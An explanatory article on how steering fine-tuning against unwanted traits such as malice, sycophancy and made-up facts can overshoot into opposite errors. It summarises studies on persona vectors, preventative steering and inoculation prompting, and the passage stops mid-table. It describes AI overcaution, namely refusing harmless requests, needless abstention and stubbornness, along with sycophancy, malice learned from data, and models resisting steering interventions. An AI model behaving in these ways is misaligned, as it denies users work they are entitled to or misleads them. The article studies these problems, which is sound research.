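# Over-correction toward opposite traits when fine-tuning is steered against a trait

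## What does steering against a trait mean, and what counts as over-correction?

In language model training, over-correction occurs when a measure against an unwanted trait pushes a model past the wanted behaviour and into the opposite error. For example, a chatbot trained to stop flattering its users may start disputing whatever they say, and a model trained not to make up facts may answer "I don't know" to questions it could have answered. Developers can work against such traits in several ways, and if one method tends to over-correct, the others may not.

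Most of these methods are used in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, to make the dataset's answers more probable. The model may learn more than the developer intended. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on arithmetic problems for which the user always proposed a correct solution. Each answer in the data praised the user, confirmed the solution and then worked it through. Because the users were never wrong, the model also learned to confirm wrong solutions. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the facts support.

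### Trait vectors and the steering coefficient

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A finished model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but its activations change with every token.

A trait vector is a direction in the space of activations that goes with a trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the usual way of finding one in 2025, under the name "persona vector". Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, follow the same recipe to find a vector for malice in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answers a set of questions twice, once under an instruction to be evil and once under an instruction to be helpful. A second model, the judge, scores every answer for malice from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep a pair only if the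 evil answer scores at least 50 and the helpful one less than 50. They average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers of each kind, and subtract:

*v* = (mean activation on answers showing the trait) − (mean activation on contrasting answers)

The contrasting answers may be neutral, as they are here, or show the opposite of the trait. This choice affects whether the vector's opposite direction is meaningful.

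To steer with the vector, the researchers multiply it by a number *c*, the steering coefficient, and add the result to the model's activations *h* at that layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *c* · *v*

Suppose a layer's activations had only two dimensions, with a mean of (5, 2) on malicious answers and (2, 3) on helpful ones. The trait vector is the difference, (3, −1). Steering with a coefficient of 2 moves an activation of (1, 4) towards malice, to (7, 2), and a coefficient of −2 moves it away, to (−5, 6).

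Papers scale their steering vectors differently, so their coefficients are not directly comparable. Grant and colleagues multiply the difference vector by the coefficient without rescaling it first, and they mainly use a coefficient of 2. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) first rescales the vector to the typical length of the activations at the steered layer, so its coefficient of 0.5 means a push half that length.

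### Why the unwanted trait goes in during training

The simplest use of a trait vector is inference-time steering, which acts on a trained model while it answers. To weaken malice, a developer subtracts the malice vector, or equivalently adds it with a negative coefficient. This does not change the weights, and the effect ends when the subtraction stops.

In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the malice vector throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If a dataset contains malicious answers, a model can predict them well only by shifting towards malice. The vector supplies part of that shift, so training changes the weights less in that direction, and less of the shift remains once the vector is removed. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on strongly malicious answers and measured a malice score of 91.7 without any defence. When they added the malice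 vector during training at a coefficient of 2, the score afterwards was 33.3. The smaller shift left to learn is only part of the explanation, since the added vector can also reverse the direction in which training pushes the activations.

So adding the vector during training and subtracting it during use serve the same purpose, while adding it during use makes the model more malicious. Papers also build their vectors in different directions, which adds to the confusion. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) subtracts the mean activation on agreeing answers from the mean on disagreeing ones. The resulting vector points away from sycophancy, and adding it to a finished model reduces agreement. This is equivalent to subtracting a vector that points towards sycophancy.

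Inoculation prompting does with words roughly what preventative steering does with a vector. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and removes it when the model goes into use. Wichers and colleagues told the model in each training prompt that the user's solution was correct, and most such prompts made it less likely to confirm wrong solutions later. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. Without that instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in English, though often still in capitals.

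A developer can also change the training examples and leave prompts and activations alone. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, built training data in which a user objects to a correct answer without giving a reason and the model keeps its answer. They used the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the good answer, and for preference training, in which the model sees a better and a worse answer to the same message and learns to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. If every example ends with the model holding firm, the model can learn to hold firm whatever the user says. This risk mirrors the one in the arithmetic data of Wichers and colleagues, though this method doesn't reverse a sign.

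| Method | When it acts | What the developer does | What remains in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | During fine-tuning | Adds the trait vector to the activations | Changed weights, no vector |
| Inference-time steering | While a finished model answers | Subtracts the trait vector | The subtraction, with unchanged weights |
| Inoculation prompting | During fine-tuning | Adds a request for the trait to the prompts | Changed weights, no request |
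| Corrective examples or preferences | During fine-tuning | Supplies or ranks answers so as to favour the wanted behaviour | Changed weights |

Most evidence of over-correction comes from inference-time steering and from corrective examples. This evidence alone does not show that preventative steering over-corrects, because in preventative steering the trait is present during training and training includes no examples of the opposite trait.

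### Five outcomes that a lower score can hide

The baseline is how strongly the model showed the trait before fine-tuning. It is easy to confuse with neutral, which is the behaviour the developer wants. A neutral model responds to the merits of the case and makes neither the original error nor its opposite. If a model flatters people a lot before fine-tuning, its baseline is far from neutral.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations about physics. The answers in the data always give a figure and often flatter the user. The developer wants the model to give figures, but takes measures to keep it from flattering users. After training, one user correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level, and another wrongly says that it boils at a higher temperature. The answers below are invented.

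| Outcome | Answer to the user who is right | Answer to the user who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No measure taken | "Brilliant! Lower, about 90 °C at 3,000 metres." | "Brilliant! Higher, about 110 °C at 3,000 metres." |
| Neutral | "Yes, lower: about 90 °C at 3,000 metres." | "No, lower: about 90 °C at 3,000 metres." |
| Below baseline, still flattering | "Good thinking! Lower, about 90 °C at 3,000 metres." | "Good thinking! It is lower, though: about 90 °C at 3,000 metres." |
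| Opposite trait | "I doubt it. Higher, about 110 °C at 3,000 metres." | "No, lower: about 90 °C at 3,000 metres." |
| Damage to unrelated behaviour | "Yes, lower." | "No, lower." |
| Incoherent text | "Boil the the lower context listen" | "Metres of of pressure identify yes" |

A model whose trait score falls below its baseline may be short of neutral, at neutral or past it. In an experiment by Grant and colleagues, a model scored 77.7 for optimism before fine-tuning and 88.7 after training on optimistic answers. With preventative steering during the same training, it scored 67.5, about ten points below its baseline, but that doesn't show that it became gloomy. The scores being compared also need to come from the same judge, because judges can differ. When Grant and colleagues had a second judge model rescore their malice results, its scores were typically about eight points higher.

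Only the opposite-trait row in the table counts as over-correction, and the opposite depends on the trait. For flattery it can be harshness, and for malice it is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. For made-up facts it is excessive hedging or abstention, where the model declines to answer as if it didn't know something it does know. For sycophancy about facts, the model can become contrarian, moving away from a position because the user holds it, as in the table, or stubborn, keeping its answer even when the user supplies good evidence against it.

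Steering can also do a different kind of harm by damaging unrelated behaviour. Grant and colleagues measured this by putting all the malicious training answers into capital letters, a harmless style that a selective defence should let the model learn. Without a defence, 99.4% of the letters in the model's answers were capitals. With preventative steering, the share was 50.8% at a coefficient of 2 and 11.5% at a coefficient of 3. The higher coefficient kept out more of the malice, but also most of the capitals. Much stronger steering made the model incoherent. At a coefficient of 100, it produced strings of programming terms and word fragments, and the sample that the researchers print scored 0 for both malice and coherence, so the malice score alone would not reveal the failure.

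Stubbornness does not appear in the table because one question from two users cannot reveal it. A stubborn model that knew the boiling point would give both of the neutral answers. A test for stubbornness has to start with a question the model gets wrong and then supply a reason to change the answer. Ma and colleagues therefore measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects without evidence, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when it receives a relevant reference note. A neutral model rarely does the first and often does the second, while a stubborn model rarely does either.

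Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that whether a change of answer is warranted depends on the support available at the time rather than on whether the new answer is correct, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a bare assertion is sometimes true. Not every test defines "stubborn" by this standard. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) scores a model as stubborn if it keeps its original, correct answer when a passage contradicts it, even though those passages are counterfactual by design.

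### Why a trait score of zero does not mean neutral

Trait scores usually come from a judge model that scores one trait at a time. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a judge with a scale from 0, "trait absent", to 100, "trait strongly present", so no score can fall below absence. On such a scale, the neutral model from the table scores 0 for sycophancy because it corrects the user who is wrong and agrees with the user who is right only because the facts support that user. The contrarian model from the table also scores 0 because it agrees with nobody. Adding more users who are right will not separate the two models if the judge scores only sycophancy. Separating them requires scoring a different property, such as whether the model accepted a true statement.

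The gap is even wider for malice, because the same judge is instructed to return "REFUSAL" instead of a number whenever the model clearly refuses. The malice score therefore doesn't show whether a model has begun to decline harmless requests.

The score often starts so close to zero that it has little room to fall. Before any fine-tuning, Grant and colleagues' Qwen model scored 0.0 for malice and 1.6 for sycophancy, compared with 20.4 for making things up and 77.7 for optimism. Even a large over-correction on malice or sycophancy could hardly show up as a drop below baseline.

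Buchan shows the floor effect in a finished model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before steering, the model agreed with false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time, and it stayed at that level when steered against sycophancy. A test made up only of false statements would therefore have shown no harm. But agreement with the matching true statements fell by 20%. The model still agreed with most of them, but it had moved toward disputing everything.

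A low sycophancy score may not reflect anything specific to sycophancy. As a control, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the open model OLMo-3 with random vectors and with vectors computed from shuffled labels. Judged sycophancy fell slightly in eight of ten comparisons.

Even when a measure can go below zero, a negative score does not always mean over-correction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gives the model a user's opinion and two possible answers, then takes the log probability of the answer that matches the opinion minus the log probability of the other. If the model puts 80% on the matching answer and 20% on the other, the score is about +1.39; with the percentages swapped, it is −1.39. But on a question of fact, a fair and well-informed model will also score far below zero whenever the user is wrong, so interpreting the sign requires knowing whether the user was right.

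Some benchmarks combine the two kinds of case in a single figure. SycEval (Fanous et al., 2025) challenges a model's answer and counts any change in correctness as sycophancy, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *FIGS* (2026) points out that a model therefore raises its sycophancy rate when it corrects itself after a valid challenge. A model can lower that rate by resisting empty pressure or by ignoring good corrections. SycEval also reports separate figures for the two directions, and only these show which has happened.

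## Why could steering during training leave a model past neutral?

Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, and the developer may add more of it than the training data contains. The model can then fit the data only by learning to offset the excess. That offset stays in the weights when the developer removes the steering vector, which can leave the model with the opposite trait.

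### A toy model

Picture a trait as a position on a line, with the original model at 0 and one trait vector as the unit of length. To fit the training answers, the model must shift by *d* towards the trait. The vector, added with coefficient *c*, supplies a shift of *c*, and the weights learn the rest:

shift learned by the weights = *d* − *c*

Once the developer removes the vector, only this learned shift remains. With *d* = 0.75 and no vector, the weights learn 0.75 and the model acquires the trait. A coefficient of 0.5 leaves 0.25 to learn, and a coefficient of 0.75 leaves nothing. At a coefficient of 2, the weights learn 0.75 − 2 = −1.25, so the finished model is 1.25 units from its starting point, in the direction opposite the trait.

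A change of −1.25 puts the model below its baseline, but whether it is past neutral depends on where it started. If the original model was neutral, the training overshot. If the original model was 1.5 units above neutral, the same training leaves it 0.25 units above, so it still flatters users too much.

The toy model makes some strong assumptions:

- The trait lies along one direction, and the model can acquire it only by moving along that direction.
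- Every token needs the same shift.
- Training continues until the model fits the data with the vector in place.
- What the weights learn with the vector present carries over in full when the vector is gone.
- The model's behaviour follows its position on the line.

Wichers and colleagues derive almost the same equation for inoculation prompting and note that it could also cover changes to a model's activations. In their version, the change in a trait equals *k* times the difference between the trait's level in the training answers and the level the prompt already elicits. The factor *k*, which the toy model sets to 1, measures how well the learning carries over once the prompt is gone. To estimate it, they had GPT-4.1 mini write answers with two traits at once, such as playfulness and brevity. They then fine-tuned the same model on these answers with a prompt that asked for only one of the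 two, and rated eight traits before and after. Across 32 comparisons, *k* was close to 1, and a little lower where the change was large. They also saw a case of "overinoculation", in which the prompt elicited more of a trait than the training answers contained and training then lowered the trait.

The subtraction applies to preference training too. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept that distinguishes better answers from worse ones. To stop a model from learning a concept, they subtract a multiple of that concept's score from the reward. If the multiple is larger than the concept's weight in the data, the remainder is negative and training moves the model away from the concept. They deliberately moved models past the baseline in one experiment, where the preference data made models more willing to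 comply with harmful requests. With a large enough correction, the models refused such requests more often than before preference training.

### Measuring the push from the training data

Grant and colleagues measured several quantities that can test the toy model. They start from the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the actual next token in the training data. The activation gradient measures how much the loss would rise if each number in a layer's activations increased slightly. Its negative is the direction that would lower the loss fastest, which is the direction the data push the activations.

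To see whether the push favours a trait, they take the cosine of the angle between it and the trait vector:

cos(−∂*L*/∂*h*, *v*)

Here *L* is the loss, *h* the activations at one layer and *v* the trait vector. The cosine is 1 if the push points exactly along the vector, 0 if it is at right angles to it and −1 if it points the opposite way. Activations have thousands of dimensions and most of the push is unrelated to the trait, so the averages are tiny and the informative part is their sign.

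The toy model makes a simple prediction about that sign. Let *w* be the shift that the weights have learned so far, and let the loss be the squared distance from the position that fits the data:

*L* = (*w* + *c* − *d*)²

push = −d*L*/d*w* = 2(*d* − *c* − *w*)

Before training, *w* is 0. If *d* = 0.75, the push is +1.5 (towards the trait) with no vector and −2.5 (away from the trait) with a coefficient of 2.

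Grant and colleagues found the same reversal on the first 200 sequences of the strongly malicious data. Without a defence, the average cosine with the malice vector was 0.0122, so the data pushed the original Qwen model towards malice. When they added the malice vector at a coefficient of 2, the cosine fell to −0.0214. Adding a random vector of the same length also produced a push against that vector, but it did not reverse the push along the malice vector. Training seems to push against any large vector added to the activations, which matters for a trait only if the added vector lies along that trait's direction.

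### Why the loss is lowest where the push changes sign

The researchers also measured the loss at different coefficients before training. Raising the coefficient slightly moves the activations at every token a little further along the vector. By the chain rule, the loss changes by the sum of the gradient's components along the vector:

d*L*/d*c* = Σ (∂*L*/∂*h*) · *v*

Adding more of the vector lowers the loss while the push points towards the trait, and raises it once the push points away. The loss is therefore lowest where the push changes sign, which in the toy model is at *c* = *d*.

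For the malicious data, the loss was lowest at a coefficient of 0.75, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The toy model's value of *d* comes from this result. At a coefficient of 2, the loss was 3.97, compared with 3.70 without the vector, so a vector this strong made the malicious answers harder to predict. It pushed the model further in the malicious direction than the data supported.

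The usual explanation of preventative steering is that the vector leaves the weights less to learn. This fits coefficients up to about 0.75, but at a coefficient of 2, where the defence works much better, the vector also gives the weights something to learn in the opposite direction.

The results for sycophancy show that the 0.75 does not measure the amount of malice in the data. On sycophantic training data, the average cosine with the sycophancy vector was slightly negative, at −0.0013, before Grant and colleagues added anything. In the toy model, *d* would then be about zero or below, and the model would learn no sycophancy. But training without a defence raised the sycophancy score from 1.6 to 94.2.

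### Where the activations end up

In the toy model, the push from training stops once the weights have offset the excess. On the first 100 training sequences, the push measured with the vector in place also shrank, from −0.0226 at the start of training to −0.0040 at the end. Training without a defence ended at almost the same value, −0.0041, so the steered model seems to have settled as fully as the undefended one.

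When the researchers removed the vector and measured the same weights, the cosine for the push towards malice was 0.0308, up from 0.0122 before training. The toy model predicts such growth because the steered model ends up further from the malicious data than it began. In the toy model, the push without the vector rises from 1.5 to 4, a factor of 2.7, while the measured cosine rose by a factor of 2.5. The close match may be a coincidence, since a cosine measures the direction of a push, not its strength.

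The activations provide a more direct test. Grant and colleagues ran the finished models on the malicious training data, with no vector or prompt added, and projected their activations onto the malice vector to measure how far they lay in that direction. Zero on this scale doesn't correspond to neutral behaviour, so only differences between models are meaningful. Compared with the original model, the undefended model's activations had moved 5.7 towards malice and the steered model's had moved 7.0 away from it.

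So the activations do overshoot, in roughly the predicted proportions. In the toy model, the steered model ends up 1.67 times as far from the start as the undefended one, in the opposite direction (1.25 against 0.75). The measured ratio is 1.23. This comparison doesn't show whether the weights offset all of the excess or only part of it.

The toy model also predicts that a model will finish training in the same place wherever it starts. A model that already has the trait has to shift less to fit the data, so the same vector should move it further back. The malice scores are consistent with this. Grant and colleagues took a model they had already made malicious and trained it further on the same data. Steering at a coefficient of 2 lowered its score by 61.0 points compared with undefended training, and lowered the original model's score by 58.4 points. Preventative steering can therefore remove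 an existing trait as well as prevent a new one, which makes an overshoot more plausible than it would be for a method that only blocks learning.

The simple subtraction holds only for moderate coefficients. At a coefficient of 2, the projection levelled off during the second half of training. At 100 it fell to −862, and at 5,000 it fluctuated widely and finished at +32. The models trained at these two higher coefficients produced incoherent text and can't be placed on a scale from malicious to kind.

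### Does the push cause the change in behaviour?

A reversed push could accompany the defence without causing it, so Grant and colleagues tested its role by altering the push during training. At every layer and token, they made the push's component along the malice vector point away from malice, made it point towards malice, or removed it. They trained for one pass through the data instead of the usual three, so the scores below differ from those of the main experiments.

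| Push along the malice vector | Malice score, no defence | Malice score, preventative steering | Malice score, inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.0 | 23.6 | 1.2 |
| Forced away from malice | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Forced towards malice | 96.1 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 43.2 | 1.1 |

The direction of the push matters. Forcing the push away from malice prevented the trait almost completely, even without steering. Forcing it towards malice made both defences fail, and raised the score to 97.7 even when the training data contained no malice. In the undefended model, the same manipulations along a random direction made almost no difference.

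The last row is harder to reconcile with the toy model. The undefended model became just as malicious as usual, but if malice were a position on a line, removing the push along that line would have left the model where it started. The model may have learned malice through other directions. Its activations may also have drifted along the malice vector, because training changes weights that all tokens share, so a change that helps at one token alters the activations at others.

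Preventative steering also kept most of its protective effect when the push was removed, lowering the malice score by 46 points, compared with 66 when the push was intact. The researchers calculated that at most about 8% of the change that steering makes to the gradient, measured by squared size, lies along the malice vector.

Grant and colleagues therefore describe the reversed push as one causal factor, not a complete account of the method. They add that forcing the push damages the model, so the experiment can show the direction of the effect but not its size. Forcing the undefended model towards malice for one pass cut its coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0, and three passes of forcing away from malice reduced coherence to zero. Their detailed analysis covers one trait in one model, trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them.

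They repeated the measurement of the push for other traits and models, and its size predicted the result poorly. The vector for making things up strongly reversed the push in the same Qwen model, but the score for that trait only fell from 99.3 to 86.0. With a vector for speaking Spanish, the push stayed slightly positive at a coefficient of 2, but steering blocked the trait completely.

### Activations can overshoot while behaviour falls short

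The steered model scored 33.3 for malice and the original model scored 0.0, even though the steered model's activations ended up further from malice. If behaviour followed the projection, the steered model should have scored 0 as well.

| Model | Push before training (cosine) | Loss before training | Projection compared with the original model | Malice score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
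| Original | – | – | 0 | 0.0 |
| No defence | 0.0122 | 3.70 | +5.7 | 91.7 |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 2 | −0.0214 | 3.97 | −7.0 | 33.3 |
| Inoculation prompting, three prompts | 0.0023 | 3.36 | +2.2 | 31.6 |

The two defended models have nearly the same malice score, although their projections lie on opposite sides of the original model's. A projection below the original's is therefore weak evidence that a model's behaviour has been over-corrected. The behaviour of the model with the lower projection suggests too little correction.

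Part of the explanation may be that both numbers are averages. The answers behind the malice score of 33.3 varied a lot rather than all being slightly malicious, and about 30% of them scored 50 or more. On one question, which the researchers picked for its wide spread of scores, the steered model's ten answers ranged from 0 to 90.

The toy model can produce a similar mixture if different tokens need different shifts. Suppose half the tokens in the data need a shift of 1.5 towards malice and the other half need none. The average is 0.75, but a vector with that coefficient supplies too little where the text is malicious and too much everywhere else. If the weights can produce different shifts in the two cases, they learn +0.75 on the malicious text and −0.75 on the rest. The model would then still be malicious in some contexts and could be over-corrected in others, even though its average position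 had not changed.

Grant and colleagues trained and tested their models with the same system prompt (the instruction that precedes a conversation), "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested the steered model with Qwen's default system prompt instead, its malice score fell from 33.3 to 4.8. The same change lowered the undefended model's score by only 6.7 points. Most of the malice that steering didn't prevent was thus tied to the context in which the model learned it, and an average position along one vector doesn't capture that dependence.

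The vector may also lose some of its influence on behaviour during training. Bhalla and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on the preferred answers from data that favoured compliance with harmful requests. They steered the model away from refusing during training so that the weights would have to learn more refusal to compensate. Adding the refusal vector to the finished model then changed its refusals less than it had before training. The drop was smaller, but still present, when they computed a new vector from the finished model. They suggest that a model has an incentive to "fight the intervention" if the steering works against the data. Training can therefore make the model less sensitive to a direction as well as move it along that direction. If this happened in the malice experiment, a shift of 7.0 away from malice would have had less effect on the answers than the same shift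 in the original model. Grant and colleagues' projections cannot show whether it did, because they measure where the activations lie and not how later layers use them.

None of this rules out an overshoot in behaviour. The steered model may have begun to refuse harmless requests, which its malice score would not show. An overshoot could also occur in a related trait. When Bhalla and colleagues kept a model from picking up one formatting habit, such as bold text, its use of other formatting, such as tables and emoji, often fell as well. Steering against flattery might similarly reduce ordinary politeness, even if the model ended up exactly neutral on flattery.

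### Does inoculation prompting carry the same risk?

Inoculation prompting follows the same logic, as Tan and colleagues also argue. The prompt narrows the gap between how strongly the model shows the trait at first and how strongly the training answers show it, so there is less pressure to learn the trait in general. Prompting and steering differ in how much of that gap they close.

Grant and colleagues used three prompts that asked for malice and picked one at random for each training example. These prompts reduced the push along the malice vector from 0.0122 to 0.0023, which is close to zero but still positive. They also lowered the loss from 3.70 to 3.36, so the malicious answers became easier to predict. The vector at a coefficient of 2 made those answers harder to predict.

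With the prompts in place, the coefficient with the lowest loss fell from 0.75 to 0.25. In the toy model, this means the prompts supplied about two thirds of the shift and left a third for the weights to learn. The measured projections are close to this. The inoculated model moved 2.2 towards malice, 39% of the undefended model's 5.7, so inoculation undershot on this measure.

The experiments suggest that a prompt works differently from a fixed vector, even one with a well-chosen coefficient. Grant and colleagues averaged the changes that the prompts made to the activations at each layer and added those averages as vectors. The vectors defended about as well as the prompts or better, but their gradients were less similar to the prompts' gradients than the gradients from undefended training were. Prompts may fit the data better because they can have a large effect on one token and almost none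 on the next, whereas a fixed vector adds the same amount at every token, whether or not it is needed. Removing the push along the malice vector also left the prompts' defence intact, so their defence does not depend on pushing the model away from malice.

Inoculation was also much less able to reduce an existing trait. Single fixed prompts lowered a moderately malicious model's score from 34.3 to 25.5 on average, while preventative steering at a coefficient of 2 lowered it to 2.1. Grant and colleagues suggest that the remaining loss limits a prompt's effect, so a prompt can do little once the model already predicts the malicious answers well. A vector has no such limit, because the developer can always raise the coefficient.

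This makes an overshoot less likely with inoculation prompting, but still possible. Grant and colleagues tried nine single prompts on sycophantic data, where the push was already slightly negative, and all nine made it more negative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single malicious prompt also reversed the push towards malice. Wichers and colleagues' equation predicts the greatest risk when a developer prompts for a much stronger form of the trait than the training answers contain, such as extreme flattery when the answers are only slightly too warm.

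## How far do stronger doses push behaviour?

In the toy model, the overshoot is largest when the training data contain none of the trait, because the weights then offset everything the vector adds. With *d* = 0, a coefficient of 2 leaves the finished model 2 units from its starting point, toward the opposite trait. A developer could easily create this situation by steering against sycophancy as a precaution, without knowing whether training on the data would have made the model sycophantic.

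### Steering when the data do not teach the trait

The team that introduced persona vectors later tested this case on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on three medical datasets, with and without preventative steering. The first dataset contained mistaken answers, which make the model more malicious, more sycophantic or more prone to making things up. The second contained ordinary answers, and the third contained answers the model had written itself. When steering, the team added the vector at every layer and tried a range of coefficients.

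The self-written answers come closest to *d* = 0, since a model has almost nothing to learn from its own text. Without steering, neither these answers nor the ordinary ones gave the model any of the three traits. With steering, the scores for sycophancy and making things up fell from baselines above zero to about zero. The malice score was close to zero before training and stayed there. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, hardly changed.

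Preventative steering changes a model even when there is nothing to prevent, and it can push a trait well below its baseline. MMLU accuracy held steady, so a general breakdown is unlikely. But the team did not score opposite traits, such as disputing true statements, answering coldly, withholding known facts or refusing harmless requests. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the models stopped at neutral.

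The result for making things up is especially hard to interpret. The original model scored about 20, so it did invent some facts. A score near zero could come from a neutral model, which stopped inventing facts but still answered what it knew, or from a model that declined every difficult question. MMLU might not distinguish the two, because its questions are multiple choice and a model that says "I don't know" in conversation may still pick the right letter.

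### How the malice score falls as the coefficient rises

More detailed results by coefficient come from data that teach a trait strongly. When Grant and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on strongly malicious answers, it scored 91.7 for malice without a defence, 63.3 with preventative steering at a coefficient of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. Each of the first two units of the coefficient lowered the score by about 30 points, and the next seven together lowered it by about 30 more. Even at 9, the score stayed slightly above the original model's 0.0.

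They also ran a finer sweep of doses on the all-capitals version of the data, which shows what else the model loses as it becomes less malicious. They measured its use of capitals on a separate set of questions.

| Steering coefficient | Malice score | Coherence score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 93.2 | 80.3 | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 79.8 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 79.1 | 97.2% |
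| 1.5 | 45.7 | 78.7 | 79.4% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 82.6 | 50.8% |
| 2.5 | 21.6 | 85.6 | 29.7% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 86.8 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 90.5 | 3.2% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 89.3 | 9.0% |

A coefficient of 1 removes about a third of the malice and leaves the capitals, a harmless habit, almost intact. Beyond that, the capitals disappear faster than the malice. At 3, the model keeps about a fifth of the malice but only about an eighth of the capitals. No coefficient in the sweep removes nearly all of the malice while preserving most of the capitals.

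The loss of capitals is damage to unrelated behaviour, not over-correction, and other vectors cause less such damage. When the researchers treated capitals as the unwanted trait while teaching the model Spanish, a capitals vector at a coefficient of 1 kept capitals out almost completely (a score of 0.3), and the model still learned Spanish.

Coherence was higher at coefficients of 6 and 9 than without a defence, so a low malice score at these settings does not come from incoherent text. Coherence was still lower than with inoculation prompting, which used a single fixed prompt and reduced malice to 1.8 on the same data, with a coherence score of 98.5.

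The four models steered at coefficients of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 scored 0.3 or less for malice, but only because their text was incoherent. All four scored zero for coherence. The shift from harmless to incoherent output happens somewhere between coefficients of 9 and 100.

The same coefficient can also have a stronger or weaker effect depending on the model. Fine-tuning without steering raised malice scores above 90 in four models. With steering at a coefficient of 9, the scores were 2.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, 12.7 for Qwen3-4B, 22.8 for Qwen2.5-14B and 23.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model had the highest remaining malice score and also lost more coherence, with its coherence score falling from 90.6 to 78.6.

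### Other traits and existing traits

The coefficient also determines how much of an existing trait preventative steering removes. When Grant and colleagues continued training their already malicious model, steering reduced the trait by 8.9 points at a coefficient of 0.5 and by 88.4 points at 9, compared with undefended training. At every coefficient they tested on both this model and the original, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the amount steering prevented in the original.

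The method therefore keeps pushing even after the trait is gone. A coefficient strong enough to correct a very malicious model pushes an already harmless model by the same amount.

Sycophancy scores followed the same curve, falling from 94.1 without a defence to 56.2 at a coefficient of 1.5, 37.2 at 2 and 3.2 at 9. As with malice, the score came close to its baseline without falling below it.

Optimism has more room to fall. Training the original model on optimistic answers with preventative steering lowered its optimism score below the baseline of 77.7. A model that had already learned from those answers also fell below the baseline, to 72.1, after a second round of training on the same data with steering. Neither model became pessimistic, since scores around 70 still indicate optimistic answers.

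Steering barely reduced the models' tendency to make things up. After training on data full of invented facts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 99.3 without a defence and 86.0 at a steering coefficient of 9. Qwen3-4B went from 99.2 to 98.5 at a coefficient of 3. Inoculation prompts lowered the scores further, to 60.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 56.3 for Qwen3-4B.

In the medical experiment, by contrast, steering took the same trait to about zero in the same Qwen2.5-7B model. Two differences could help explain the gap. The medical answers did not teach the model to make things up, while the answers in Grant and colleagues' data taught little else. The medical experiment also added the vector at every layer, while Grant and colleagues added it at one. If the data account for much of the gap, a coefficient that is far too weak for one dataset could be more than enough for another, and a developer could not judge the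 risk of overshoot from the coefficient alone.

Stronger doses can also affect other traits. Grant and colleagues trained a model on sycophantic answers while steering with the malice vector. At a coefficient of 5, the sycophancy score fell from 94.1 to 59.2. In the reverse experiment, steering with the sycophancy vector at the same coefficient lowered the malice score only from 91.7 to 81.4. The two vectors have similar lengths, so a difference in dose does not explain the asymmetry. A developer who scores only the trait the vector targets could miss some of a high coefficient's effects.

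### Finished models: a rise, then a breakdown

Researchers have run many more sweeps on finished models, where testing each coefficient requires new answers but no new training. Most of these sweeps add a trait instead of subtracting it, so they provide more evidence about how far a model can move before it breaks than about the opposite trait.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried coefficients from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviours, including sycophancy, using capital letters and impersonating Marie Curie. A judge model scored each answer for the behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

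Trait scores typically rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Coherence averaged 49.3 across all steering trials, compared with about 88 when the researchers instead prompted the model to behave in the desired way.

At the far end of these curves, therefore, the text has broken down and no longer answers the question. It shows little of any trait, so a lower sycophancy score there doesn't mean that a large push towards sycophancy has made the model less sycophantic. A few formatting habits were exceptions and continued to strengthen at higher coefficients.

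The position of the peak depended partly on how well the researchers had estimated the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors from a few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from more examples remained effective at higher ones. Across the 50 behaviours, the distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with steering success (−0.045).

### Sudden changes and new behaviour

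A model can also jump to a different behaviour. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model working as an agent. In each of 50 scenarios, the model could search the web, run code, read and write files or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user, and in 38% of scenarios it used no tool.

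Yap built vectors for five traits, using trained classifiers instead of differences between means, and added them with coefficients of 1, 2, 3 and sometimes higher.

| Trait vector | What happened as the coefficient rose | Far end |
|---|---|---|
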